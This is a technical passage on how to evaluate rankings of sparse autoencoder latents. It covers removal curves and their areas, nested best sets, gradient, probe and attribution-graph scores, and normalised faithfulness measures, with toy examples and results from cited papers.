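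The plain gradient is not among the four. It equals $d_i \cdot w$, which ignores how active the latent is. A latent with a weight of 2 and an activation of 1 contributes 2, and one with a weight of 1 and an activation of 5 contributes 5, but the gradient ranks the first higher. In the video experiment, the probe reads the latents directly, so their effects on its class scores add, but *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* sorts latents by weight alone. That order may not be the best one even in this favourable case, and the steep drop after 10 removals doesn't show that it is.

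### When the best sets are nested

Most experiments ablate latents in the middle of a model, where nothing guarantees that effects add. The second half of premise 2 requires less than additivity. Suppose the output measure is the probability of one of two answers, and the latents' contributions add up to the logit difference between them. Effects on the probability don't add, because the same change in the logit difference moves a probability of 0.5 much further than one of 0.99. But the $n$ latents that lower the logit difference most also lower the probability most, so the best sets are still nested.

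Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) prove in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* that if the best sets are nested, the order with the best area gives the best subset of every size. They work with image regions and with restoration, but the proof carries over to the removal of latents. If the best sets are nested, some order produces all of them by adding one latent at a time. No other order can do more damage after any number of removals, so this order has the best area. Any other order with the same area must match it at every point, because doing less damage at any point would make its area worse.

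Møller and colleagues call this property monotonicity and describe it as "arguably unrealistic for many real world models". They add that anyone who presents a single map of relative importance already assumes it, because without it each number of features would need a different map. That is a fair point against a rival method, but it doesn't make the assumption more likely to be true.

Nesting is also not enough for the argument, because a ranking can give the best set of every size and still misplace a feature. In the earlier "and" model, A and B supply 10 points only together, and C supplies 3 by itself. The most damaging single removal is A or B. If A is removed first, the 10 points are gone and removing B as well achieves nothing, so the best pair is A and C. The best sets are nested, and the order with the best area is A, C, B. This order puts B last, although B is interchangeable with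 A and has a larger single-ablation effect than C (10 against 3) and a larger Shapley value. The tie between A and B doesn't cause the problem, since A, C, B would be the only best order if A also supplied one point by itself.

No other way of scoring the latents one by one would fix this. Removing A, removing B and removing both each cost 10 points. If A's score is $a$ and B's is $b$, the three prediction errors are $|10-a|$, $|10-b|$ and $|10-a-b|$, which always add up to at least 10. *Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2023) derives lower bounds of this kind for larger products of input features and finds that the smallest possible total error grows exponentially with the number of features. Much of that growth occurs because the total runs over all subsets, whose number doubles with each added feature. The paper's more useful result here is that, if a function is a sum of products,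 one score for each product is enough to predict every removal without error. The right unit to score is therefore sometimes a group of latents.

### When no order is best at every size

In the original "or" model, where either A or B is enough for the 10 points and C adds 3, the most damaging single removal is C but the most damaging pair is A and B. Since that pair doesn't include C, the best sets are not nested. A and B are interchangeable, so the six possible orders give only three curves:

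| Order of removal | Intact | 1 | 2 | 3 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 13 | 13 | 3 | 0 | 5.33 |
| C, A, B | 13 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 6.67 |
| A, C, B | 13 | 13 | 10 | 0 | 7.67 |

The order A, B, C scores best on area even though removing A first doesn't change the output. It puts C last, the only latent whose removal from the intact model does change the output. A researcher who used area to choose between rankings would therefore reject the ranking by single-ablation effect. The order A, B, C happens to match the Shapley values, but the researcher couldn't tell from the area alone which measure it tracks.

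Restoring latents favors a different order. The best latent to restore first is A, worth 10 points, and the best pair is A and C, worth 13, so the best sets are nested and the best order is A, C, B. That order has the worst of the three removal curves. In the "and" model, the best sets are nested for removal but not for restoration. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that such conflicts are general. They compare sufficiency, comprehensiveness and infidelity. Infidelity checks whether the scores predict the size of output changes. For any two of the three criteria, they find a case in which the two rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They argue that the requirement of faithfulness is incomplete, and that the choice of criterion needs a justification that starts from what the explanation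 claims. If the explanation claims to rank individual latents, the area under a removal curve is hard to justify by that standard, because after the first removal it measures only the effects of removing sets.

A single order can fall far short of the best possible result at some steps. *General Bounds for Incremental Maximization* (Bernstein, Disser and Groß, 2017) studies projects that are built one piece at a time, such as transport networks, and that should be as useful as possible at every stage. In one of its examples, a two-part path is useful only once both parts are in place, and no building order comes close to the best result for both one piece and two. A and B are like that path, because removing them does damage only once both are gone. If removing C did 0.01 points of damage instead of 3, an order that began with C would have done only 0.01 points after two removals, when 10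 was possible. An order that began with A would have done no damage after one removal, when 0.01 was possible.

The loss is limited if each removal does less damage the more latents have already gone, and no removal ever helps. In *Incremental Submodular Maximization*, Bienkowski, Blikstad and colleagues (2026) call the unavoidable loss the "price of incrementality". Their results are about optimisation in general, but applied to ablation they prove that some order always does at least about 73% of the best possible damage at every set size, and that in one constructed case no order can guarantee more than 80%. The older guarantee, about 63%, is for the greedy order, which at each step removes whichever latent does the most further damage. Sorting latents once by a fixed score is not greedy in this sense, because it doesn't remeasure the remaining latents after each removal. The condition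 of diminishing damage fails when latents back each other up, since removing A then does more damage after B has gone.

### How little the curve says about individual ranks

Suppose a ranking has the latents at positions $k$ and $k+1$ in the wrong order. Swapping them can change the curve only at $k$ removals, because the same set of latents is missing at every other point. This is true whether or not effects add. If they do, the area changes by the difference between the two effects divided by $N$. In the four-latent example, swapping the latents with effects 3 and 2 moved the area from 2.50 to 2.75. Among 10,000 latents, a swap with the same difference would move it by 0.0001.

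The order can also be wrong without changing the plotted curve, because researchers measure at only a few set sizes. Any order of the latents added between two measured sizes gives the same plot. When Tiwari and colleagues removed 16 latents at once and then 54, any of about 21 trillion orders of the first 16 would have given the same result. In another test, they trained a mask to pick the latents that contribute most to a probe's output. Thirty passed the threshold, and they ablated the top 16 to match the size of their other sets. Matching the sizes makes the comparison between sets fair, but it isn't evidence about the order within any set.

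*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) has a particularly clean result of this type for in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. Ablating nine latents together at the last position of the prompt cut accuracy on one task from 100% to 18.4%. Ablating nine other latents with similar activation frequency and strength left it at 93.6% on average. This is strong evidence that the nine latents jointly matter for the task, and the paper claims only that the selected sets matter. All 362,880 possible rankings of the nine would fit the result equally well.

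Rankings can therefore contain many errors and still compare well with others. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, tested this on a sentiment classifier, ranking the words in sentences that averaged 19 words. They added random noise to the ranks, swapping many pairs of words, and every method's scores got worse. But even at the highest noise level, with a standard deviation of four ranks, the method that had scored best on area still did. Premise 3 is reasonable for gross errors, such as putting the important latents at the bottom of the list, but it fails almost completely for the claim that the fortieth latent matters more than the forty-first.

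### Rankings made to fit the curve

The method that did best in that test was a direct search. The area depends only on the model, the input and the order, so Zhou and Shah asked why anyone should invent an influence score and hope for a good area when one can look for the best order. They used beam search, which builds the order one word at a time and keeps the 100 most promising partial orders at each step. The target combined removal and restoration. The table shows the area for removal alone, where higher is better, and how well each ranking agrees with the effects of removing each word by itself:

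| Ranking | Area for removal | Rank correlation with single-removal effects |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 0.740 | 0.438 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.527 |
| Single-removal effect | 0.509 | 1.000 |
| Random | 0.218 | 0.004 |

LIME fits a linear model to the classifier's behaviour on altered copies of the input. If the effects of removing words were additive in this classifier, sorting words by their single-removal effects would have given the best area. That ranking's area was far worse than the best, and the ranking with the best area agreed only moderately with the single-removal effects. What happened with A, B and C also happens in a trained network, at least when the units are words.

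Searching for the best order is expensive, and researchers have found ways to make it cheaper. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PhaseWin*, speed up a greedy search over image regions by discarding weak candidates early. They also correct a common justification for greedy search. If $G(X)$ is the output with only the regions in $X$ present, and $U$ is the whole image, the usual target is

$$F(X) = G(X) + G(U) - G(U \setminus X)$$

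which adds what the regions achieve alone to the damage from removing them. The greedy guarantee needs diminishing returns, and Gu and colleagues prove that $F$ can't have them unless effects add. One can see why from the fact that $F(X) + F(U \setminus X)$ is always $2G(U)$. If additions to $X$ brought diminishing returns, the same formula read from the other side would make them increasing, and both can hold only if returns are constant. Greedy search still does well in practice, but not for the reason people usually give.

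Møller and colleagues' method, Ra-NEM, does the optimisation in advance by training a second network to rank the regions of an image from the classifier's internal activations. During training, they pick a set size $k$ at random, keep only the top $k$ regions, and adjust the ranking network to make the classifier's original answer as probable as possible. Since every size is equally likely, this amounts to training on the area under the curve. They add random noise to the scores so that they can estimate a gradient, which a hard choice of the top $k$ would otherwise block. On 1,000 test images, Ra-NEM had the best average score across four classifiers, though it came fifth on one of them. Its average restoration area minus removal area was 0.494, compared with 0.422 for RISE. Its lead also depended on what replaced the missing pixels. On one classifier, it beat RISE by 0.20 with zeros but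 only 0.06 with a blur.

When a score is derived without reference to the curve, a good area confirms a prediction that could have failed. Ra-NEM is trained to optimize the area, so a high value mainly shows that the training worked. Because the test images were new, it also shows that, for most set sizes, the top regions together preserve or destroy the classifiers' answers better than the sets other methods choose. Møller and colleagues defend the method in much the same terms, arguing that even without nesting it learns to select good subsets of any size. That is useful, but the training does not address the separate question of whether one region matters more than the next.

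Testing whether a good area goes with a correct explanation requires models whose workings are known. Zhou and Shah made such models by changing the training data so that a classifier had to rely on particular planted words to do well. Their search and LIME both found single planted words perfectly. When they planted whole sentences for both classes, 67% of the search's top-ranked words were planted, compared with 72% for LIME and 70% for the plain gradient. Yet the gradient's removal area on the ordinary classifier had been 0.327, less than half that of the search.

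## Influence scores and how well they predict the effect of removal

Researchers rank latents using either observational or interventional scores. An observational score is based on how active each latent is and what the model outputs when it runs on ordinary prompts. An interventional score measures or estimates how changing a latent affects the output. Removing a latent is an intervention, so an observational score can predict the effect of removal only if the score happens to be linked to that effect.

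### Activation size, decoder norm and probe coefficients

The simplest observational score is a latent's average activation, $\mathbb{E}[f_a]$, or its average squared activation, $\mathbb{E}[f_a^2]$. Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025), in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, prove that the squared version is linked to the effect of removal under strong assumptions. Changing the latent has to move the output along a fixed direction $u_a$, in proportion to the change and equally on every prompt, and the output has to carry Gaussian noise with a fixed variance $\sigma^2$. The expected KL divergence after zero ablation is then

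$$\mathbb{E}[D_{\mathrm{KL}}] = \frac{\|u_a\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}[f_a^2]$$

The fraction is the output's sensitivity to that latent. A latent with an average squared activation of 4 and a sensitivity of 1 has an effect of 4, while one with 1 and 9 has an effect of 9. Ranking latents by activation size therefore gives the right order only if sensitivities don't vary enough to reverse it. Activation size can still help find a useful group of latents. Muhamed and colleagues used it to pick latents that respond more to text about bioweapons than to ordinary text, then clamped them to negative values on relevant inputs. Gemma-2-2B's accuracy on four-option questions that it had always answered correctly fell to 29.64%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

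The decoder norm, $\|d_a\|$, is the length of a latent's decoder direction. Researchers have used it to order removals in Chronos, a forecasting model. Its value depends on a convention, since doubling $d_a$ and halving $f_a$ leaves the SAE's output unchanged, and many SAEs fix every decoder direction at length 1. The product $f_a\|d_a\|$ is unaffected by this rescaling and equals the size of the edit that zero ablation makes, though a large edit need not have a large effect.

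Other observational scores relate a latent's activity to the output. A linear probe on one latent fits the slope

$$\beta_a = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(s_a, Y)}{\mathrm{Var}(s_a)}, \qquad s_a = d_a \cdot h$$

where $Y$ is the output and $h$ is usually the activation at the last token. The correlation between $s_a$ and $Y$ is the same slope in different units. Multiplying $\beta_a$ by the change that ablation makes to $s_a$ gives a prediction for the ablation.

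### Gradients and measured effects

Ablating every latent separately gives the single-ablation effects exactly, but each one takes a run of the model. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla 70B for a single prompt of 1,024 tokens. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once, from two forward passes and one backward pass per pair of prompts. It multiplies the change in a latent by the gradient of the output:

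$$\hat\Delta_a = \mathbb{E}_x\big[(f_a - r_a)\; d_a \cdot \nabla_h m(x)\big]$$

If an experiment edits several token positions, the estimate sums over them. When the reference value $r_a$ is zero, the estimate is gradient times activation. Kramár and colleagues take the absolute value on each prompt before averaging. This keeps a latent near the top even if its average effect might be zero because it raises the output on half the prompts and lowers it on the rest.

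Integrated gradients replaces the single gradient with an average over $k$ points between the original activation and the ablated one:

$$\hat\Delta_a^{\mathrm{IG}} = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[(f_a - r_a)\;\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} d_a \cdot \nabla_h m\big(h - \tfrac{j}{k}(f_a - r_a)\,d_a\big)\Big]$$

where the gradient is taken at the activation in brackets. If only this latent changes along the path and the output is smooth, the estimate approaches the exact single-ablation effect as $k$ grows. The variant in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* follows a path between two whole inputs instead. That scores all components together but gives up the guarantee. For SAE latents, Marks and colleagues found attribution patching generally accurate, with some underestimates that integrated gradients significantly improved.

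A score can also be a measured effect of something other than removal. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, amplify one latent at a time and record the change in

$$C_k = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in \text{top } k} \log p_j$$

which is low when the model is confident in its $k$ most likely next tokens. Choosing latents by the size of this change improved steering, where researchers amplify a latent to push the model's text towards a concept, by 52.52% over the best earlier criterion based on outputs. The score is causal, but a latent that matters when amplified may do little when removed.

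### What ordinary prompts leave open

Suppose two latents always have equal activations, $f_1 = f_2$. Then the outputs $2f_1$, $2f_2$ and $f_1 + f_2$ are identical on every ordinary prompt. Removing the first latent eliminates all of the output in the first case, none in the second and half in the third. No correlation, probe or statistical test can distinguish these cases, however many ordinary prompts it uses.

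Guo and colleagues prove more generally that observational scores cannot determine the first-order effect of an edit outside the directions in which activations vary on ordinary prompts. Adding to the model's response a linear function that is zero on all of those activations leaves every observational score unchanged, but can give such an edit any first-order effect, positive or negative. The result does not apply if the average edit stays within the observed directions, or if there are grounds to rule out such alternative responses. In their experiments, each group of comparable prompts had at most eleven members, and at the median almost the entire average steering edit lay outside the directions those prompts covered, though a larger sample might cover more.

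Researchers who have the model itself can compute gradients, which supply the missing information. Guo and colleagues write $\rho$ for the change that a probe predicts and $\alpha$ for the change that the gradient predicts, and split the difference exactly:

$$\rho - \alpha = s + c - e$$

The term $s$, the Stein residual, arises when the output is curved, so that a line fitted across prompts has a different slope from the output at each prompt. The omitted-variable term $c$ arises when the probe's measurement moves together with something the edit leaves alone, or when the edit changes something the probe doesn't measure. The term $e$ is a covariance between the size of the edit and the gradient. Guo and colleagues give a small example of each, and one can work out the actual change for comparison:

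| Term at work | Activation | Output | Edit | Probe | Gradient | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $s$ | −1 or 1 | $x^3$ | add 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| $c$ | $x_1 = x_2$ | $x_2$ | add 1 to $x_1$ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| $e$ | 0 or 2 | $x^2/4$ | set to 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |

In the last row, the edit is large on the same prompts where the gradient is large. Multiplying the average activation by the average gradient gives −0.5, while multiplying them prompt by prompt and then averaging gives −1. This matters for ablation because latents are rarely active, so their activations vary a lot relative to the average. The covariance was larger than the product of averages for 17–52% of the latents that Guo and colleagues selected, depending on the model.

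In the last row, removal lowers the output by 0.5 on average, as the probe predicts, while the gradient predicts a drop twice as large. The decomposition explains why a probe and a gradient disagree, but only ablation can show which is closer to the actual effect.

### Tests on four models

Guo and colleagues ran such tests on GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, using an SAE at one layer of each model. The eleven tasks included naming capitals, completing patterns and simple arithmetic. They first took the latents with the largest probe coefficients and moved the activation slightly along each latent's decoder direction. The coefficient was typically 130 to 400 times the measured effect per unit of movement. The gradient was almost exact, and it was closer than the coefficient for all 380 latent–task pairs. The gradient's accuracy here was nearly guaranteed, because a gradient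 is by definition the effect of a very small step.

Ablation is a larger step and a harder test. They took latents that FDFI had selected, a statistical method that tests which latents an output depends on while allowing for correlations among them. They zero-ablated each one alone on up to 200 prompts per task and compared the result with both predictions:

| Measure | GPT-2 | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
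|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct sign, gradient | 92% | 91% | 93% | 97% |
| Correct sign, probe | 21% | 22% | 17% | 35% |
| Correlation with actual effect, gradient | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.97 |
| Correlation with actual effect, probe | 0.24 | 0.20 | −0.05 | 0.42 |

The probe did worse than chance because it used only the last token. If a latent was inactive there, the probe predicted no change, which counted as a wrong sign. Much of the gap therefore comes from the choice of token position. Probes that averaged over positions mostly avoided this problem, but their predictions still had the opposite sign to the gradient estimate for 16–54% of latents.

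A score can get every sign right and still put the latents in the wrong order, so the correlations are more informative than the signs for judging a ranking. Correlations of about 0.6 on the two Gemma models are low enough that many latents could be misplaced. Guo and colleagues also used steering to test how often each score ranked the most influential latent first across 28 combinations of model and task. Random choice would have been right in about 3. With steps of one standard deviation, the gradient was right in all 28, the FDFI statistic in 4 and the probe coefficient in 2. With steps as large as the latent's maximum activation, the gradient was right in 16, and with steps five times that size, it was right in 5.

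FDFI misplaced, for example, the latent whose removal made Gemma-2-9B more likely to answer "Turkish". Ablating it raised the probability of that answer by about 0.05, yet FDFI ranked it only 23rd of the 39 latents it selected for the task. Ablating the latent that FDFI ranked first raised the probability by 0.004, although the edit was four times as large. The gradient predicted both results. On a prompt about Lebanon, the first-ranked latent changed the probability of "Arabic" by about 0.0001 and the 23rd by 0.014. A high FDFI rank means strong statistical evidence that the output depends on the latent, not that the effect is large. The rule that picked this example favoured the gradient, since it required a case where the gradient-selected set had done better.

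Comparing whole sets of latents gives better evidence. For each of 28 combinations of model and task, Guo and colleagues used some of the prompts to choose up to ten latents by each score, then ablated each set on held-out prompts. In all 28, the gradient-based set had a larger average effect than the sets chosen by correlation, rank test or probe coefficient. On Gemma-2-9B, ablating the gradient-based set moved the answer's log-probability by 2.165 standard deviations, compared with 0.028 for the probe's set. This gap is partly because the probe tended to select latents that were rarely active, but the gradient-based score still led these three scores after each effect was divided by the size of the edit.

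The gradient-based set outperformed FDFI's in 23 of 28 cases. Its average lead was 0.492, with an interval from −0.179 to 1.441, so the data don't establish a difference between the two methods. Since FDFI uses no gradients, this suggests that observational scores have some use for finding influential latents, though FDFI ranked them poorly within the set it found.

### When gradients mislead

How well gradients predict the effects of interventions depends heavily on the model. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compares attribution patching with actual patching, which replaces a component's activation with its value on another input, in two models that control robots. The rank correlation was 0.972 for GR00T N1.7 and 0.097 for π0.5. In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) report a correlation of 0.006 for the outputs of MLP layers in GPT-2 Large,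 which rose to 0.956 when they replaced the gradients with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation. The interventions in both papers swap much larger parts of a model than one latent, which may be why the results for SAE latents are usually better.

Kramár and colleagues identify two ways the gradient misses an important component. One is saturation, where the output is flat around the current activation but not further away. An attention head that already puts nearly all its weight on one token has almost no gradient, yet a large enough change could redirect it. The other is cancellation. If a component has a large positive effect by one route and a slightly smaller negative effect by another, a small error in either estimate can make the total look close to zero.

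One proposed check is to actually ablate or patch the top-ranked components. This exposes components with inflated scores, but not important ones that gradient-based scores ranked low. Patching random subsets of the remaining components can help find those and bound how large a missed effect could be. A removal curve that stops after the top few hundred latents doesn't include this second check.

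Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, derive a correction from the next term of the Taylor expansion. If an edit changes the activation by $\delta$, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the output, then

$$\text{actual change} = \nabla m \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H\, \delta + \text{remainder}$$

For the output $x^2/4$ at $x = 2$, the gradient predicts a change of −2 from setting $x$ to zero. The second-order term adds 1, which gives the correct change of −1. Dividing the size of the second-order term by the size of the first-order term gives a reliability score, here 0.5. This score can be used to identify doubtful estimates without any ablation. Zhang and Wang found that most of the error came from the layers after the component. Corrections based only on the curvature at the component made the estimates worse. On Llama-3.1-8B, applying their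 correction in five small steps reduced the error by up to 82%.

### Influence through an attribution graph

A latent in an early layer often affects the output through later latents. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, a paper from Anthropic, score it by adding up all such routes. They replace the model's MLP layers with a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE whose latents reproduce what the MLP layers compute. For one prompt they then draw an attribution graph, which links input tokens, active latents, error terms and output logits. The edge from a source $s$ to a target $t$ is

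$$a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s\to t}$ is the weight of the linear connection between them, with attention patterns held fixed.

To get a score, they replace each edge by its absolute value and rescale so that the edges entering each node sum to 1. With the results in a matrix $A$, whose rows are targets and columns are sources, total influence over routes of every length is

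$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

A latent's influence score is its average entry in the rows of $B$ for the output tokens, weighted by their probabilities.

Taking absolute values removes the sign, so the score doesn't distinguish a latent that supports the answer from one that opposes it. It also prevents opposing routes from cancelling. Suppose latent P is the only input to latents Q and R, and Q raises a logit by 5 while R lowers it by 5. Q and R each get an influence of 0.5. P gets 0.5 through each, for a total of 1, the highest in the graph, even though removing P doesn't change the logit.

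Ameisen and colleagues tested the score on 20 prompts in an 18-layer research model. They ablated each latent in turn and measured the KL divergence from the intact model. On a log–log scale, influence correlated best with the measured effect, followed by the direct edge to the output and then activation size. In a second test, they compared a latent's influence on each later latent with the change in that latent's activation after ablation. The Spearman rank correlation was 0.72. Graph influence is thus a fairly good guide to which latents matter on a given prompt, and including indirect routes makes it a better predictor than the direct edge alone. But with a rank correlation of 0.72, many latents with adjacent ranks could still be in the wrong order, and neither test required the score to predict the sign of an effect correctly.

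Two latents with the same influence can also differ widely in effect. In *CIRCUS*, Parekh (2026) pruned each attribution graph under several settings and kept the part that remained under all of them. Copying in those nodes' activations from a prompt with a different answer shifted the logits towards that answer by 19.4 on average over 20 prompts. The same number of other nodes, matched on influence, produced a shift of 1.6, less than the 6.8 for random nodes.

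Part of the problem may be that a graph keeps the set of active latents fixed. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, tested this on TopK SAEs. Zeroing one latent changed which latents the next layer's SAE selected in 74–89% of cases. On one pair of SAEs in Pythia-70M, recomputing the selection in the graph cut the median error in the predicted latent activations from 0.739 to 0.121. But predictions of the model's output on subject–verb agreement got worse, because the latents that entered or left the active set implied a larger change than actually occurred in the model.

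### Scores that are already effects

Interventional scores predict the effect of removal better, but this makes the curve weaker as independent evidence. If the score is the single-ablation effect on the same prompts, the first drop in the curve must equal the top score. If effects also add, each later drop must equal the score of the latent removed at that step. Even a model in which no latent matters much would then produce a curve that falls fastest at the start. A gradient score has the same problem to the extent that it accurately predicts the ablation effect. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge a similar issue with their graphs, where experiments on direct connections between latents are "nearly forced to be confirmed" because the graph and the experiment use the same linear weights. They consider the real test to be whether the graph predicts the knock-on effects correctly.

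Defenders of these curves have two good replies. First, testing on new prompts can reveal a bad score. The highest of thousands of noisy scores are high partly by chance, so the effects of those latents should shrink on prompts not used for scoring. Second, each score describes a single latent, whereas the curve removes latents together, so it also tests whether their effects add. The set comparison by Guo and colleagues tested latents together and on new prompts. On Gemma-2-2B, the sets chosen by FDFI had an average effect 0.209 standard deviations larger than that of the gradient-based sets, even though the gradient-based sets were built to maximise a first-order approximation of the quantity being tested.

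The second reply also suggests comparing the curve with the running total of the scores, which is a more demanding use of it. For the ten latents in the gradient-based set, the predicted changes on the Lebanon prompt added up to 0.187 standard deviations, and removing all ten together produced a change of 0.188. On the Turkey prompt, the predicted changes added up to 0.479 and the actual change was 0.381, so the sum overstated the joint effect by about a quarter.

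## Testing monotonicity and faithfulness

A degradation curve that falls steadily looks like the product of a good ranking, and researchers often call such a curve monotonic. The word can mean at least three things:

- The curve never recovers, so each removal leaves the output the same or worse.
- The steps shrink, so each removal does no more damage than the one before.
- The ranks agree, so latents with higher scores have larger single-ablation effects.

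(Møller and colleagues use it for a fourth, nested best sets.) The earlier example of four latents with additive effects of 5, 3, 2 and 1 shows how far apart these are:

| Order of removal | Output after each removal | Never recovers | Steps shrink | Rank correlation with effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 3, 2, 1 | 6, 3, 1, 0 | yes | yes | 1.0 |
| 5, 2, 3, 1 | 6, 4, 1, 0 | yes | no | 0.8 |
| 1, 2, 3, 5 | 10, 8, 5, 0 | yes | no | −1.0 |

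The curve falls at every step in all 24 possible orders, because each removal subtracts a positive number. A steadily falling curve therefore supports a ranking no more than it supports the reverse ranking.

A perfect ranking can also fail this test. Suppose three latents have additive effects of 5, 3 and −2, so the last one pushes against the model's answer. The intact output is 6, and removing the latents in the correct order gives 1, −2 and 0. The curve rises at the end because the ranking correctly puts the opposing latent last. Tiwari and colleagues saw a similar reversal, as their flip rate fell again once they reached latents that pushed the other way.

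Shrinking steps are much better evidence of a correct ranking if effects add, because only the sorted order then produces them. If effects don't add, a wrong order can produce shrinking steps and the correct order can fail to. Suppose damage grows with the square root of the total weight removed. Removing latents with weights of 3, 5, 2 and 1 in that order gives steps of 1.73, 1.10, 0.33 and 0.15, which shrink although the first two latents are in the wrong order. If damage grows with the square instead, as KL divergence roughly does for small changes to the logits, the correct order gives steps of 25, 39, 36 and 21, which don't shrink consistently. When an experiment doubles the number of removed latents between measurements, the steps double even if every latent does the same damage, so one has to divide each step by the number of latents it covers.

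The curve doesn't show whether the ranks agree. For that, researchers have to ablate each latent alone and correlate the effects with the scores.

### Measures of faithfulness

Two standard measures of faithfulness are the areas for highest-first removal (comprehensiveness, where higher is better) and lowest-first removal (sufficiency, where lower is better).

Another family of measures uses the scores themselves, not just their order. One draws many random sets of $n$ latents, adds up the scores $s_a$ in each set, and correlates the totals with the damage from removing each set:

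$$r_n = \mathrm{corr}_{|S|=n}\Big(\sum_{a \in S} s_a,\; \Delta(S)\Big)$$

A stricter version, called sensitivity-n, requires the summed scores of a set of features to equal the damage from ablating that set. An advantage of these measures is that they can test sets other than those built from the ranking, which are the only sets a curve tests.

However, the result depends on $n$. In the "or" model, either A or B supplies 10 points and C supplies 3, so scoring the latents by their Shapley values gives 5, 5 and 3. The correlation over single latents is −1, because C has the lowest score and is the only latent whose removal changes the output. The correlation over pairs is +1, because A and B have the highest total score and removing them together does the most damage. Scoring by single-ablation effect reverses both signs. Edin and colleagues make a related point about sensitivity-n. If either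 of two inputs is enough for an output of 1, each score must be 0 to predict the effect of removing one input, but the two scores must add up to 1 to predict the effect of removing both.

Most SAE latents are inactive on any given token, so removing a small random set usually has almost no effect, and the correlation then mostly reflects noise. Drawing the sets only from active latents reduces this problem.

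### Why areas from different models don't compare

The earlier toy models A and B had perfect rankings and different areas, because model B relied on fewer inputs. Edin and colleagues add two models in which inputs interact. Each has one pair of inputs worth 0.7 and another worth 0.3. In one model either member of a pair is enough, and in the other the model needs both. An exhaustive search over orders gives the range of possible areas:

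| Model | Lowest possible area | Highest possible area |
|---|---|---|
| A (weights 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1) | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| B (weights 0.7, 0.2, 0.1, 0) | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| Either member of a pair suffices | 0.325 | 0.60 |
| Both members of a pair needed | 0.65 | 0.925 |

The worst possible order for the last model has a larger area than the best possible order for the model above it, so comparing the two models' raw areas cannot show how good their rankings are.

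Their remedy, normalised AOPC, places the area between the limits for that model and input:

$$A_{\text{norm}} = \frac{A - A_{\min}}{A_{\max} - A_{\min}}$$

An area of 0.65 becomes 0.60 for model A, 0.55 for model B and 0 for the model that needs both members of each pair.

Trained classifiers differ just as much. On short Yelp reviews, the highest possible area averaged about 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so an area of 0.25 would be nearly perfect for the first model but poor for the second. Edin and colleagues found eleven papers at leading machine-learning venues that had compared raw areas across models. When they normalised the areas, the order of the models changed, sometimes drastically. On a dataset of news articles, the Kendall rank correlation between the models' comprehensiveness rankings before and after normalisation was only 0.25. The order of scoring methods within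 each model barely changed, with correlations of 0.81 to 0.99. This is expected because normalisation only shifts and stretches the scale for a given model and input, so it can change which method scores best only by changing how much each input counts in the average.

Finding the exact limits requires trying all $N!$ orders. Edin and colleagues approximate them with a beam search like Zhou and Shah's, which takes about $BN^2$ model runs for a beam of $B$ partial orders. A beam of 5 was enough on most of their datasets, but the news articles required a beam of 1,000, perhaps because some words matter only in combination. Even with a beam of 5, the search would take 500 million runs per prompt for 10,000 latents, but a feasible 12,500 for a shortlist of 50.

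A shortlist also keeps idle latents from shrinking the difference in area between good and bad rankings. Suppose model A had 96 further inputs that did nothing, and every ranking correctly put them last. The area would rise from 0.75 to 0.99 for the best order of the four real inputs, and from 0.50 to 0.98 for the reverse order. Edin and colleagues suspect that this kind of dilution explains why normalisation made less difference on long texts than on short ones.

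### Which end of the ranking goes first

Highest-first and lowest-first removal can rank scoring methods differently. The best evidence comes from work on image classifiers. Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, compared standard scoring methods under 40 set-ups, which varied the classifier, the number of image regions and what replaced the removed regions. Removing the most important regions first produced 17 different rankings of the methods, and removing the least important first produced 23. In one set-up, integrated gradients ranked first of three well-known methods under one removal order and last under the other. Blücher and colleagues point out that anyone promoting a method could pick the set-up that favours it.

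Their explanation uses $R$, the average area under the output curve when regions are removed in random order, on a scale from 0 to 1. A highest-first order can improve on random by at most $R$, and a lowest-first order by at most $1-R$. If removing almost any few regions makes the classifier fail, $R$ is close to zero and highest-first removal can hardly distinguish a good ranking from a random one. If the classifier tolerates most removals, $R$ is close to one and lowest-first removal has the same problem.

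Blücher and colleagues therefore subtract the highest-first area from the lowest-first area. This difference equals comprehensiveness minus sufficiency, and a random order scores zero on average. With this measure, the 40 set-ups produced only 7 different rankings, which differed only in the order of neighbouring, low-ranked methods.

A stable benchmark can still favour one kind of importance over another. In the "or" model, the order A, B, C gets the highest combined score, 1.33. The order C, A, B, which ranks the features by single-ablation effect, gets the lowest, −1.33, which is worse than random.

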